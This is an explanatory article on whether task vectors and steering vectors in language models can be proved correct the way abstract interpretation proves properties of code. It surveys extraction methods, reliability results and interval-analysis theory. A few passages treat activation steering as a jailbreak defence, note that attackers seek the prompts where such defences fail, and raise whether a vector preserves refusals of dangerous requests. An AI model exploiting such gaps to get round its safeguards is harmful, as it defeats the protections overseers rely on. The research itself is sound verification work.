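# Can internal task representations be verified the way program analysers verify code?

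## What is an internal task representation, and what would it mean to verify one?

An internal task representation is a pattern of numbers inside a language model that encodes which operation the model is to perform, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital. Researchers can copy this pattern from one run of the model into another, where it often triggers the same operation. Program verification tools prove that a property of some code, for instance that it never divides by zero, holds on every possible run. Verifying a task representation in this sense would mean proving what a copied pattern will do in runs other than the one it came from.

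Given the text "dog, perro; cat, gato; house,", a capable language model continues with "casa", although the text never mentions Spanish or translation. Researchers can take a suitable vector (a list of numbers) from this run and add it to the numbers the model computes in a second run, where the text contains an English word but no examples. The model then often translates the word. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* with GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. Given the start of a sentence explaining what the word "children" means, GPT-J continued with "offspring of the human species". When they added the English-to-Spanish vector, it continued with "niños".

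### Inside a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list; GPT-J's list has about 50,000. Like nearly all current language models, GPT-J is a transformer: a stack of layers that process a vector for each token in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe these vectors as a running sum, which they call the residual stream. The sum at each position starts as a vector that stands for the token itself, and every layer then adds its own output to it. A layer has two kinds of parts. Attention heads move information from one token position to another, while a small network called a multilayer perceptron works on each position separately. In the notation of Todd and colleagues, slightly simplified, the residual stream at the last token after layer ℓ is

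h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + m(ℓ) + a(ℓ, 1) + … + a(ℓ, J),

where m is the output of the multilayer perceptron and each a is the output of one of the J attention heads. GPT-J has 28 layers with 16 heads each. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score for every token in its list. These scores are the logits, and the token with the highest logit is the model's best guess at what comes next.

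An activation is a vector that the network computes at one layer and one token position for a given input. Activations change with the input, while the weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same.

The translation example above relies on in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made the term familiar with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. In the paper's few-shot setting, the prompt typically held 10 to 100 worked examples followed by an unfinished one, which the model completed with no change to its weights. In its zero-shot setting, the prompt held an instruction and no examples. In research on task representations, however, "zero-shot" usually means that the prompt holds only the query, with no examples or instruction, so the model has almost nothing from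 which to infer the task.

Since the weights are identical in both settings, whatever makes the model translate in only one of them must be in the activations. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) proposed in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* that the earlier layers condense the examples into a single vector encoding a rule, and the later layers apply that rule to the query without going back to the examples. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model answers "Yellow"; the vector at the last arrow would then stand for something like "name its colour". To test this, they ran the model on a query with no examples and replaced the activation at the arrow with one from a run that had examples. Across seven models and 18 simple tasks, the model kept around 80 to 90 percent of its few-shot accuracy. Without the replacement, it reached 10 to 20 percent.

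Hendel and colleagues replace an activation, whereas Todd and colleagues add a function vector to it. The function vector v is the sum of the average outputs of a few attention heads, and adding it to the existing activation h gives h′ = h + v. This difference matters for a proof because replacement puts the same known vector in the residual stream at that layer and position for every prompt, while the result of addition still varies with the prompt.

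The term "task vector" was coined by Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, for the change in a model's weights after further training on a task. Adding that change to a model edits it permanently, for all inputs, while an activation vector affects only the runs in which somebody inserts it. Hendel and colleagues knew of the earlier use when they borrowed the name, and both senses are still in use. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) defines a task vector as a difference of weights, while *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) uses the term "exclusively" for activations. A theorem about one kind does not apply to the other. From here on, "task vector" means a task representation that comes from the activation at one layer.

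### Testing and verifying

Everything known so far about what these vectors do comes from testing them. The function vectors of Todd and colleagues raised average zero-shot accuracy over six tasks from 8.2 to 83.8 percent in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and from 5.5 to 57.5 percent in GPT-J. These figures count only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten examples. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) even uses measured accuracy in its definition, counting a task vector as successfully formed when the model's accuracy with the vector is close to its few-shot accuracy and higher than its zero-shot accuracy.

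Testing can show that a system worked on a particular set of 1,000 prompts, whereas verification aims to show that it works on every input in a specified set. If a fault affects one prompt in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 prompts will miss it about nine times in ten.

The classic example of the limits of testing comes from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), he considered a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, about 18 million billion, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. Any feasible test therefore covers a negligible share of them and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

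*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a commentary on the remark, points out that it has an exception. If the set of inputs is small enough to run through completely, testing all of it is a proof. This applies to task vectors as well. The English–Spanish list that Todd and colleagues used has 5,200 word pairs. It is feasible to run all 5,200 words through the model in one fixed prompt format, and if every answer were right, that would be a proof for those words in that format. But people don't limit their use of language models to a list of words in a fixed format. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 3 × 10²³ prompts of just five tokens, and checking a million of them per second would take about ten billion years.

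Dijkstra's solution was to stop treating the mechanism as a black box. If its internal structure shows why a few cases work, the same reasoning may show that all the others must work too. Task representations look promising for this approach because they are a piece of internal structure that researchers can locate and move. But Hendel and colleagues say they do not explain how the model forms the vector or how it uses it. Three years later, *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components* (2026) still describes how task information is organised within such a vector as only partially understood.

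### The parts of a verified claim

In *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*, Patrick Cousot, one of the founders of the theory behind many program analysers, describes verifying a program as showing that it cannot reach an erroneous state in any environment where it might run. Testing checks a subset of the possible runs, while abstract interpretation covers a superset of them by running the program on descriptions of sets of values instead of the values themselves. Any verified claim has the same three parts: an object (here, the program), an input domain (the environments) and a property (never reaching an erroneous state).

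For a transplanted vector, the object to verify is a particular network with particular weights, together with the vector and the layer and token position where it is added. Todd and colleagues stress that a function vector triggers a procedure that the rest of the network carries out, rather than performing the task itself. When they added the vector in a model's late layers, it had almost no effect. Success with one network also does not guarantee success with another. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that attempts to trigger tasks with function vectors in Google's Gemma 3 models had not yet succeeded.

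The input domain is the set of inputs over which the claim is made, and measured results can vary widely with the choice of inputs. Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J five ordinary sentence openings and added their antonym vector at the last token of each, and then at every token the model generated. The share of correct antonyms ranged from 46.0 percent for one opening to 67.7 percent for another. A claim that the vector makes GPT-J produce antonyms must therefore specify the prompts before it can be judged true or false.

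The property is harder to define for language than for arithmetic. A multiplier has one correct output for each pair of numbers, but the English word "answer" can become "respuesta" or "contestar", depending on whether it is a noun or a verb. Todd and colleagues had to filter their list so that each word had one accepted translation, and where a translation took several tokens, they checked only the first. Their accuracy figures therefore measure how often the token with the highest logit is the first token of the listed translation. Unlike "translates correctly", that property is precise enough to prove or refute.

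A tool that tries to prove such claims is sound if, whenever it reports that a property holds, the property holds on every input in the domain. It is complete if it can establish the property whenever the property holds, so that it raises no false alarms. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a tool that never reports that the property holds is sound, and one that always does is complete. Cousot explains that automatic program analysers cannot in general be both, and that they give up completeness to keep soundness. A tester who runs 1,000 prompts without finding a failure and then declares that the property holds everywhere gives up soundness instead, because the property may fail on an untested prompt.

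### Why an overseer would want a proof

Elhage and colleagues observe that people keep discovering capabilities in large models, including problematic ones, years after training. These discoveries come from situations that nobody thought to put in a test suite. Dijkstra's argument for demanding a fully correct multiplier applies here too. Over its lifetime, the circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of the possible multiplications, but its users needed every possible result to be right because nobody knew in advance which multiplications would come up.

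A language model's inputs may also come from an attacker. Researchers already use interventions on activations to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. A high average success rate provides little assurance here, because an attacker looks for the prompts where the defence fails and uses them.

Small failure rates also compound. Dijkstra pointed out that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with probability about pᴺ. A system with a hundred parts that each work 99 percent of the time, independently of one another, would work about 37 percent of the time. Building a larger system from transplanted representations would require each one to work far more reliably than experiments have measured so far.

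An overseer would also want to know what else the vector does. Todd and colleagues took their translation vectors from prompts that asked for single words. In running text, the English–French vector sometimes turned the rest of the sentence into French, and the English–Spanish vector led GPT-J to write "I usually pense sobre zapatos" in a sentence about thinking of shoes. The researchers added the vector at every new token in these runs, so some spillover is unsurprising. Still, such an output would count as a success if accuracy were scored only by whether the right word appeared.

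### The exact question

Let M(x) be a model's output on a prompt x, and let Mᵥ(x) be its output on the same prompt with a vector v inserted at a fixed layer and position. Let f be the operation that v is supposed to represent, with f(x) the correct answer to the query in x, and let D be a stated set of prompts. If v is transplanted into the model, can one prove that Mᵥ(x) = f(x) for every x in D, and that nothing else that matters changes?

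The first half requires a proof that Mᵥ(x) = f(x) for every x in D, including prompts that nobody has tried. In the second half, "nothing else" cannot be literal, because inserting a vector always alters some of the model's numbers. Someone has to list the features of M(x) that Mᵥ(x) must preserve, such as the language of the surrounding sentence or the refusal of a dangerous request, and then prove that it preserves them for every x in D.

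## How are task representations extracted and transplanted, and how reliably do they work?

Proving anything about Mᵥ(x) requires knowing exactly what v is and where it goes. In 2023, Todd et al. and Hendel et al. independently introduced the idea of a transplantable task representation and published procedures for obtaining such vectors.

### Building a function vector

In a simpler first experiment, Todd and colleagues ran GPT-J on prompts that demonstrate antonyms, averaged the activation at the last token after layer 12, and added this average at the same layer in a run whose prompt was only a new word. GPT-J then produced the antonym 24.3 percent of the time. To get a stronger effect, they turned to the attention heads, which carry information from the examples to the last token.

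Their method uses two sets of prompts for each task t. A correct prompt lists example pairs and ends with a query, as in "big: small, hot: cold, fast:". A shuffled prompt has the same form, but its answers are in random order, so nothing systematic links the two words in a pair. The researchers kept only the correct prompts for which the model ranked the right answer first.

For head j in layer ℓ, they averaged the output a(ℓ, j) at the last token over all correct prompts for the task. Call this average ā(t, ℓ, j). To find out how much the head matters, they ran the model on a shuffled prompt p, overwrote the output of that one head with its average, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer y rose:

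CIE(ℓ, j) = P(y | p, with a(ℓ, j) replaced by ā(t, ℓ, j)) − P(y | p).

CIE stands for causal indirect effect. If the replacement lifts the probability of the right answer from 0.10 to 0.25, the head scores 0.15 on that prompt. Averaging the scores over all shuffled prompts and all tasks gives one number per head, and the heads with the highest numbers form a set A. For GPT-J, the researchers put 10 of the model's 448 heads in A, and for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 they used 100 of 5,120. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of these heads:

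v(t) = Σ ā(t, ℓ, j), over all heads (ℓ, j) in A.

Because the scores are averaged over tasks, the same ten heads of GPT-J are used for every task. The antonym and translation vectors differ only in the averages that are summed. The last step adds v(t) to the residual stream at the final token, about a third of the way up the network (layer 9 in GPT-J and layer 26 in the large Llama 2).

The function vector v(t) must act through the nonlinear computations of the layers above it, because a fixed offset between a word and its answer could not produce antonyms. If adding v to the vector for "big" gave the vector for "small", adding v to the vector for "small" would have to give the vector for "big". For a word w and its opposite w′, this means w + v = w′ and w′ + v = w, which together give 2v = 0, so the offset would have to be zero. The function vector's near-total loss of effect in late layers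 fits with its reliance on the layers above. A proof about Mᵥ would have to follow the vector's influence through roughly two thirds of the network.

### Accuracy with and without the vector

Todd and colleagues tested the vectors on six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English–French translation, past tenses and plurals. They added the vectors to shuffled prompts and to prompts with only a query. The table gives average accuracy in percent, again counting only queries that the model answers correctly with ten good examples.

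| Model | Shuffled, without vector | Shuffled, with vector | Query only, without vector | Query only, with vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

The function vectors worked much better on shuffled prompts than on bare queries, perhaps because even wrong examples show the model the format and the kind of word to produce. The simple average of activations did far worse than the function vector on bare queries, raising GPT-J's accuracy to only 9.5 percent.

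Accuracy also varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In one set of results for GPT-J on bare queries, the vector for capital cities reached 83.2 percent and the one for past tenses 19.7 percent. On 34 further tasks, average accuracy on bare queries was 46.1 percent for GPT-J and 74.2 percent for Llama 2. When the researchers varied the prompt layout in 20 ways, GPT-J's average on the original six tasks fell to 40.0 percent, with a standard deviation of nearly 17 points.

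### Adding vectors to form a new task

If function vectors behaved like the parts of a program, one could combine two that work and expect the result to work. Todd and colleagues tested this with tasks on lists. Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", the task First-Copy asks for "Italy", First-Capital for "Rome" and Last-Copy for "France". A vector for Last-Capital, whose answer is "Paris", should then follow from the other three:

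v(Last-Capital) = v(Last-Copy) + v(First-Capital) − v(First-Copy).

The subtraction removes "first" and "copy", which leaves "last" and "capital". The researchers built eight such vectors for GPT-J. They compared each one's accuracy with that of a function vector extracted directly from examples of the combined task, and with the model's own accuracy with ten examples in its prompt. This time they counted all queries, including those the model gets wrong even with examples in its prompt.

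| Task | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last-Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| Last-Capitalize | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Last-Country-Capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Last-English-French | 45% | 16% | 6% |
| Last-Present-Past | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Last-Singular-Plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Last-Capitalize-First-Letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Last-Product-Company | 35% | 30% | 41% |

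For three tasks, the composed vector did better than even the ten examples. On capital cities, it scored 60 percent against 32. But composition almost always failed for antonyms and French, and it reached only 29 percent for past tenses and plurals, which GPT-J gets right about 90 percent of the time with examples. The researchers suggest that composition may depend on separate mechanisms for selecting a word from the list and for transforming it. They have no rule for predicting which sums will work, so a guarantee about two vectors would not yet extend to their sum.

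### The task vector

Hendel and colleagues used a shorter procedure, with no search over heads. Their hypothesis, that the examples S affect the answer to a query x only through a single vector, can be written as

M(S, x) = g(x; θ(S)),

where θ(S) is the vector and g is the computation in the later layers. An ordinary run need not work this way, since attention heads can mix the query into θ and can look back at the examples at any later layer.

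"In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors" extracts the task vector θ from a prompt whose examples are followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →". θ is the activation at the arrow after layer L, and using a dummy keeps the real query out of it. Inserting θ into a run without examples keeps the examples out of g, the computation that applies the task to the query. L was chosen by testing different layers on a development set, and accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in LLaMA models of three sizes.

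They also tested what happens when the vector conflicts with examples in the prompt. When the examples showed how to name the next letter of the alphabet but the inserted vector came from a capitalisation task, the model capitalised the letter 77 percent of the time. With examples of past tenses and a vector for "-ing" forms, it produced the "-ing" form 95 percent of the time. The vector largely overrode the examples, at least in the three pairs of tasks they tried.

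The procedure gives a slightly different vector for every choice of examples and dummy query. Hendel and colleagues extracted 50 vectors per task from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and found that each task's vectors formed a distinct cluster. A guarantee would have to cover either one specified vector from the cluster or a region containing all of them.

### When the representation appears, and how long it lasts

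Both recipes usually read the representation at the last token before the answer. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* examined whether it also exists elsewhere in the prompt, using Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The prompts marked questions with "Q:" and answers with "A:", and the researchers transplanted activations by replacement, as Hendel and colleagues had done. Activations from the colon just before the answer restored the task on a bare query. Activations from the "Q", the colon after it, the line break before the "A" and the "A" itself restored almost nothing on most tasks, even when the researchers inserted them at the matching token.

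Yet the activations at all of these tokens contained information about the task. A linear classifier could use them to identify almost perfectly which of 14 tasks a prompt demonstrated. Being able to decode a task from an activation is therefore no evidence that transplanting the activation will make the model perform the task.

Vectors from prompts with more examples generally worked better, except on two counting tasks, which ask how many of three words are colours or fruits. On those tasks, even vectors from prompts with 32 examples recovered less than half the accuracy that the models reached with the examples themselves. The researchers tentatively suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which a vector at one token and one layer may not capture.

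The effect can also fade as the model writes its answer. When a prompt called for different operations on successive words, the transplanted vector typically triggered only the first. Vectors for the later operations formed at the commas before the later answers, and inserting vectors at those commas alone did not fully restore those operations. But in some tasks that repeat one operation or work on a whole list, a single insertion worked through to the end of the answer. Anyone making a claim about Mᵥ for answers of several words would therefore have to specify how far into the answer it applies.

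### Negation

Most of the tasks so far map one word to another. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) tested GPT-J and the newer Qwen3-4B on two tasks closer to understanding a sentence. In one, the model had to find the negating word, such as "not" in "I do not call customer service often." In the other, it had to identify the negation's scope, the part of the sentence it applies to. The test set had 1,078 sentences from real reviews.

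Vectors achieved about 90 percent accuracy in GPT-J and 80 percent in Qwen3-4B at finding the negating word. For scope, they achieved between 0 and 50 percent, depending on the model and on whether it had to copy out the scope, bracket it or name its last word. As in the work of Todd and colleagues, these figures count only sentences that the model gets right when given ten examples. GPT-J found the negating word in 62 percent of sentences with ten examples, so 90 percent of those is only about 56 percent of all test sentences.

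Replacement tended to work better than addition for scope. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that a vector added in a late layer cannot correct what earlier layers have already computed, whereas replacement overwrites it. They also found that the models struggled with scope, so the weak results may reflect the models' limits as much as the method's.

### Changing the prompts

A vector can also carry over features of its source prompts that are unrelated to the operation. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports that function vectors extracted from French prompts about antonyms pushed larger models towards French antonyms. Vectors from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket, the token that begins an answer such as "(a)". Vectors from Spanish prompts pushed models towards French almost as strongly as those from French prompts did, which suggests that they encoded something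 like "foreign language" in general. These failures matter for a guarantee because a vector may induce the right operation and still change something else.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the largest test of transfer between prompt formats. It covers 12 tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. For each task, Nadaf wrote eight templates, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =", and tested vectors from each template on the other seven, which makes 4,032 combinations across all tasks and models. Nadaf defines a "function vector" as the difference between the average activation on prompts with examples and the average on prompts without, rather than as a sum of attention head outputs.

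For the tasks that worked best on the base version of Llama, accuracy fell by less than ten points when the template changed. English–Spanish translation lost about 18 points. For some tasks, the choice of model mattered far more. The vector for hypernyms (words for a broader category, as "animal" is for "dog") succeeded 8.5 percent of the time in base Llama and 90.2 percent in base Gemma. These figures are favourable because Nadaf tried many layers and strengths and reported the best accuracy, while someone who deploys a vector has to choose both settings in advance.

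Nadaf also found that steering with the vector lowered mean accuracy in at most 1 percent of cases. Nadaf notes that the vector could still push the model away from the correct answer on many individual inputs.

### Steering vectors and inputs pushed the wrong way

Evidence about individual inputs comes mainly from research on steering towards traits and attitudes. The usual method, contrastive activation addition, starts from pairs of texts that differ only in the answer. One dataset asks whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. One text of the pair ends with the short-sighted choice and the other with the patient one. If h(x, y⁺) and h(x, y⁻) are the activations at the answer token for the two versions, the steering vector is the average difference over the dataset,

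v = average of [h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)],

and steering replaces h with h + λv, where the number λ sets the strength.

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) applied this method to 40 datasets with Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. It measured the logit of the answer that shows the trait minus the logit of the other answer at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a straight line whose slope is called the steerability. If the slope is negative, adding the vector makes the answer that shows the trait less likely, and the input is called anti-steerable.

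In every dataset, the slopes varied widely and some were negative. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that the vector's effect had the wrong sign. This does not necessarily change the model's answer, because one logit's lead over another can shrink without disappearing. A change of format cannot explain these results, because the vectors came from the same kind of question as the test inputs.

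Part of the variation came from irrelevant features. Some vectors worked better when the desired answer was option A, and others when it was option B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the answer positions in the data they used to make the vectors. In many datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

They then added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts tended to work on the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen (1 would mean the order of the datasets stayed the same). Transfer was somewhat worse where the instructions changed the model's unsteered behaviour more. This is a drawback because people mostly want to steer a model towards things it does not already do.

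### Predicting where steering fails

If failures followed a recognisable pattern, one could exclude the inputs that cause them and make a claim about the rest. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for such a pattern in the geometry of the activations. The thesis covers 36 of these datasets with Llama 2-7B-Chat, building each vector from 250 pairs and testing it on 500 other prompts.

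Two properties predicted reliability. The first is how well the individual differences h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻) agree in direction with their average, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them. In the six most steerable datasets, the differences pointed largely the same way, while in the six least steerable they were scattered, with some at right angles to the vector. The second is how cleanly the two groups of activations separate along the steering direction. Braun measures this by the distance between the group means divided by their typical spread:

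d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(variance⁺ + variance⁻)).

Datasets with a higher d′ were easier to steer and had fewer anti-steerable inputs. Braun's explanation is that one fixed direction is too simple to approximate how the model represents some behaviours. Changing the prompts used to extract the vectors did not solve the problem, because seven kinds of prompt gave vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well. Both measures describe a whole dataset, so they can indicate that a vector is unreliable but not which inputs it will push the wrong way.

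In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made predictions for individual prompts. They steered three small models (Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B-it and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct) towards 150 concepts, from using emojis to writing as a caring peer. Using 50 prompts, two ways of making the steering vector and dozens of steering strengths, they generated 1.42 million responses. Another language model sorted these into three groups: successes, which answer the prompt coherently and show the concept; responses in which the concept is missing; and responses in which steering has ruined the answer.

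Overall success rates ranged from 10.7 to 23.2 percent, depending on the model and method. These rates include many strengths that were too weak or too strong, so they understate what careful tuning can achieve. But the range of strengths that worked varied greatly between concepts, and less between prompts. For some concepts, a small increase in strength was enough to go straight from no effect to incoherent text.

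Fan and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict the outcome from activations at the first few generated tokens, comparing the steered run with an unsteered pass over the same text. For the average difference, the more predictable method, the classifier's macro-F1 was about 0.8 on familiar concepts and 0.72 on new ones. Macro-F1 gives the three outcomes equal weight and equals 1 for perfect prediction. To tune the steering, the researchers tried up to 20 strengths in order of the classifier's ranking. They found nearly as many successes as an exhaustive search while generating about 11 percent as much text. The classifier is too inaccurate to serve as a filter for a guarantee. It correctly identified only 68 to 77 percent of the responses in which the concept was missing, so some failures would probably pass as successes.

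### Average success and the worst input

The accuracies in all these experiments are averages over sampled prompts, whereas a guarantee must hold for every prompt. Llama 2's average on bare queries is impressive, but about one query in six was still a counterexample to the claim that Mᵥ(x) = f(x) for every x in D.

Even a perfect score would not show how a vector performs on its worst input. In Nadaf's experiments, the plural vector scored 100 percent on a list of 90 words in one of the models, but this does not measure how it would perform on rarer nouns or on prompts written to make it fail. The scoring was also lenient, since an answer counted as correct if the right plural appeared anywhere in the first five tokens. Testing more prompts would give a more certain estimate of the average, and statistical methods can put bounds on that average, but the bounds hold only for prompts drawn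 in the same way as the sample.

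## How do program analysers prove things about code, and what does soundness cost?

Many program analysers use abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977. These analysers run a program on descriptions of sets of values, such as "a whole number from 0 to 10".

### Sets of values and their descriptions

The theory starts from a program's concrete semantics, Cousot's term for the set of all its possible executions. No computer can work out this set for an arbitrary program, but if a larger set containing it is free of errors, the original set is too.

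For a single instruction f, let f(X) be the set of results that f produces from a set X of input values. If f doubles a number, then f({1, 3}) = {2, 6}. The analyser stores a description of X rather than X itself, and the description comes from a fixed collection called the abstract domain. In the interval domain, for example, a description is a lower and an upper bound, either of which may be infinite.

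Two maps connect sets with descriptions. The abstraction map α takes a set to its most precise description, and the concretization map γ takes a description to the set of all values it covers. For intervals of whole numbers, α({1, 3}) = [1, 3] and γ([1, 3]) = {1, 2, 3}. The extra value 2 appears because no interval covers 1 and 3 without it. The two maps fit together by the rule

α(X) ⊑ a exactly when X ⊆ γ(a),

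where ⊑ means "is at least as precise as". A description a therefore covers the set X exactly when a is the best description of X or a looser one.

Intervals can also come from testing. Daikon records the values of a program's variables during test runs and reports properties that held in every run. If a variable stayed between 0 and 10 throughout, Daikon can report this only as a likely invariant, because another run might take the variable to 11. *Elusive but Coverable* (Carpenter and Giacobazzi, 2026) uses Daikon to illustrate the difference between abstracting the results of executions and executing a program on abstractions.

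### The soundness condition

For each instruction f, the analyser needs a counterpart f♯ that works on descriptions. The counterpart is sound if

α(f(X)) ⊑ f♯(α(X)) for every set X.

On the left, the real instruction runs on the real values, and α then describes the results. On the right, α describes the values first, and the counterpart runs on the description. The condition requires the description on the right to cover every concrete result. Ranzato and Tapparo, in *Generalizing the Paige-Tarjan Algorithm by Abstract Interpretation*, give an equivalent form that starts from a description a:

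f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f♯(a)) for every description a.

Among all sound counterparts, one is the most precise. This is the best correct approximation,

f*(a) = α(f(γ(a))),

which takes all the values that a covers, applies f to each and describes the results. If f is the absolute value and a is [−3, 2], then γ(a) contains the six whole numbers from −3 to 2. Their absolute values are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so f*(a) = [0, 3]. A counterpart is sound exactly when it equals f* or is looser. In practice, γ(a) is often infinite, so the designers of an analyser write a direct formula and prove it sound. For addition, they can simply add the bounds: [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d].

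Soundness carries over from single instructions to whole sequences. If a program runs f and then g, and both counterparts are sound, then

g(f(γ(a))) ⊆ g(γ(f♯(a))) ⊆ γ(g♯(f♯(a))).

The first inclusion holds because f♯ is sound and a larger set of inputs to g cannot give fewer results. The second holds because g♯ is sound. Designers can therefore prove soundness once for each kind of instruction and it holds for every sequence of those instructions, but there is no such rule for sums of function vectors.

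### Where precision is lost

Precision does not carry over in the same way. Ranzato and Tapparo illustrate this with a domain that records only the sign of a whole number. Its descriptions are "no value", "zero or less", "zero", "zero or more" and "any number".

Squaring loses no further precision in this domain. The set {−3, 2} has the description "any number", and the square of any number is "zero or more". Squaring the actual values first gives {9, 4}, whose description is also "zero or more". Both methods give the same description for every other set as well.

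An analyser that tracks only the signs of numbers can lose information when it adds them. The sum of −1 and 1 is 0, which has the description "zero". But the analyser records −1 only as "zero or less" and 1 only as "zero or more", and the sum of two such numbers can be any number. Its answer, "any number", is sound because it includes 0, but useless because it rules nothing out.

An instruction is complete in a domain if the two routes always agree, so that α(f(X)) = f♯(α(X)) for every X. In the sign domain, squaring is complete but addition is not. No choice of f♯ makes addition complete, because any complete f♯ must equal f*, and f* is incomplete for addition.

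A complete analysis gives the most precise result its domain can express, but that result may include values the code never produces. For example, the squares of the whole numbers are 0, 1, 4, 9 and so on, whereas "zero or more" also covers 2 and 3. The result is still precise enough to rule out false alarms about any property that is itself a description in the domain. If the property is b, the claim to prove is f(X) ⊆ γ(b), which is equivalent to α(f(X)) ⊑ b. A complete analysis computes α(f(X)) exactly, so it proves the claim whenever the claim is true.

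The interval domain is more precise than the sign domain, but it also loses information. Suppose x is either −1 or 1, and a program divides by the absolute value of x. This is safe because the divisor is always 1. However, the smallest interval containing both values of x is [−1, 1], which also contains 0. The best correct approximation of the absolute value turns this into [0, 1], so the analyser warns of a possible division by zero. The warning is a false alarm because no run of the program can produce this error. Bruni and Gori (2024), in *Program analysis*, give a version in which x can be any odd number. The absolute value is then at least 1, but the interval analysis again puts the lower bound at 0.

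An analyser can use the best approximation of each instruction and still miss the best approximation of the whole program. Suppose a program sets y to 1 if x is zero or more and to −1 otherwise, then sets z to the absolute value of y. The final z is always 1, so the best interval for it is [1, 1]. An analyser that works one instruction at a time finds y in [−1, 1] and then z in [0, 1].

A shorter program that just sets z to 1 computes the same value, and the analyser returns [1, 1] for it. The analyser's precision therefore depends on how the code is written as well as on what the code computes. Carpenter and Giacobazzi cite an earlier proof that this dependence occurs in every domain except the trivial ones, which keep either all information or none.

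If every step is complete, the whole computation is complete. *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View* (Monniaux, 2023) gives the example of casting out nines, a method schoolchildren once used to check long sums and multiplications. Replacing every number with its remainder after division by 9, at every step, gives the same final remainder as doing the full calculation and taking the remainder once at the end.

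Adding descriptions to the domain can make an analysis complete. Bruni and Gori report that the smallest extension of a sign domain that makes addition complete is the interval domain. But Baldan, Bruni and colleagues (2025) warn in *Model Checking as Program Verification by Abstract Interpretation* that the smallest sufficient extension is often far too detailed and may even be the concrete domain itself, in which case the analyser would have to handle the actual sets of values.

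### Loops and widening

A loop can repeat any number of times, so the analyser runs its body on descriptions repeatedly until the result stops growing. The final description is an invariant, a property that holds every time execution reaches that point. Intervals may never stop growing. If a variable starts at 0 and rises by one on each pass, the analyser finds [0, 0], [0, 1], [0, 2] and so on. To make the analysis end, designers use widening, a deliberate jump to a looser description. For intervals, widening usually substitutes infinity for a bound that keeps moving. The result is sound because it covers everything the smaller intervals would have covered.

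Monniaux gives a loop in which this jump goes too far. The variable i starts at 0. On each pass it either stays the same or rises by one, and it returns to 0 as soon as it exceeds 42. At the end of each pass, the program asserts that i is below 1,000. The interval [0, 42] is an invariant and would prove the assertion. After a few passes, however, widening replaces the rising upper bound with infinity, giving [0, ∞).

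Analysers often try to recover precision by running the loop body once more from the widened interval, a step called narrowing. This doesn't help much here because an infinite upper bound stays infinite on passes where i stays the same. The analysis therefore reaches the assertion with [0, ∞) and cannot confirm it. Only values below 1,000 pass the assertion, so the analysis ends with [0, 999]. It never finds [0, 42], although the interval domain can express it.

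The outcome can also surprise users, since less information about a starting value can give a better result. If i starts anywhere from 0 to 42 rather than at exactly 0, the analysis succeeds, because the loop body never takes i outside [0, 42] and no widening is necessary. Monniaux shows that adding an irrelevant variable can also make the result worse. In his example, a variable i is always 0 or 1, and interval analysis can establish this. He then adds a variable j that counts how long i has been 0 and has no influence on i. The analysis now describes the pairs (i, j) by a polygon, here a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, n). As n grows, the triangle's slanted side keeps moving, so widening removes that side, which was the only upper limit on i.

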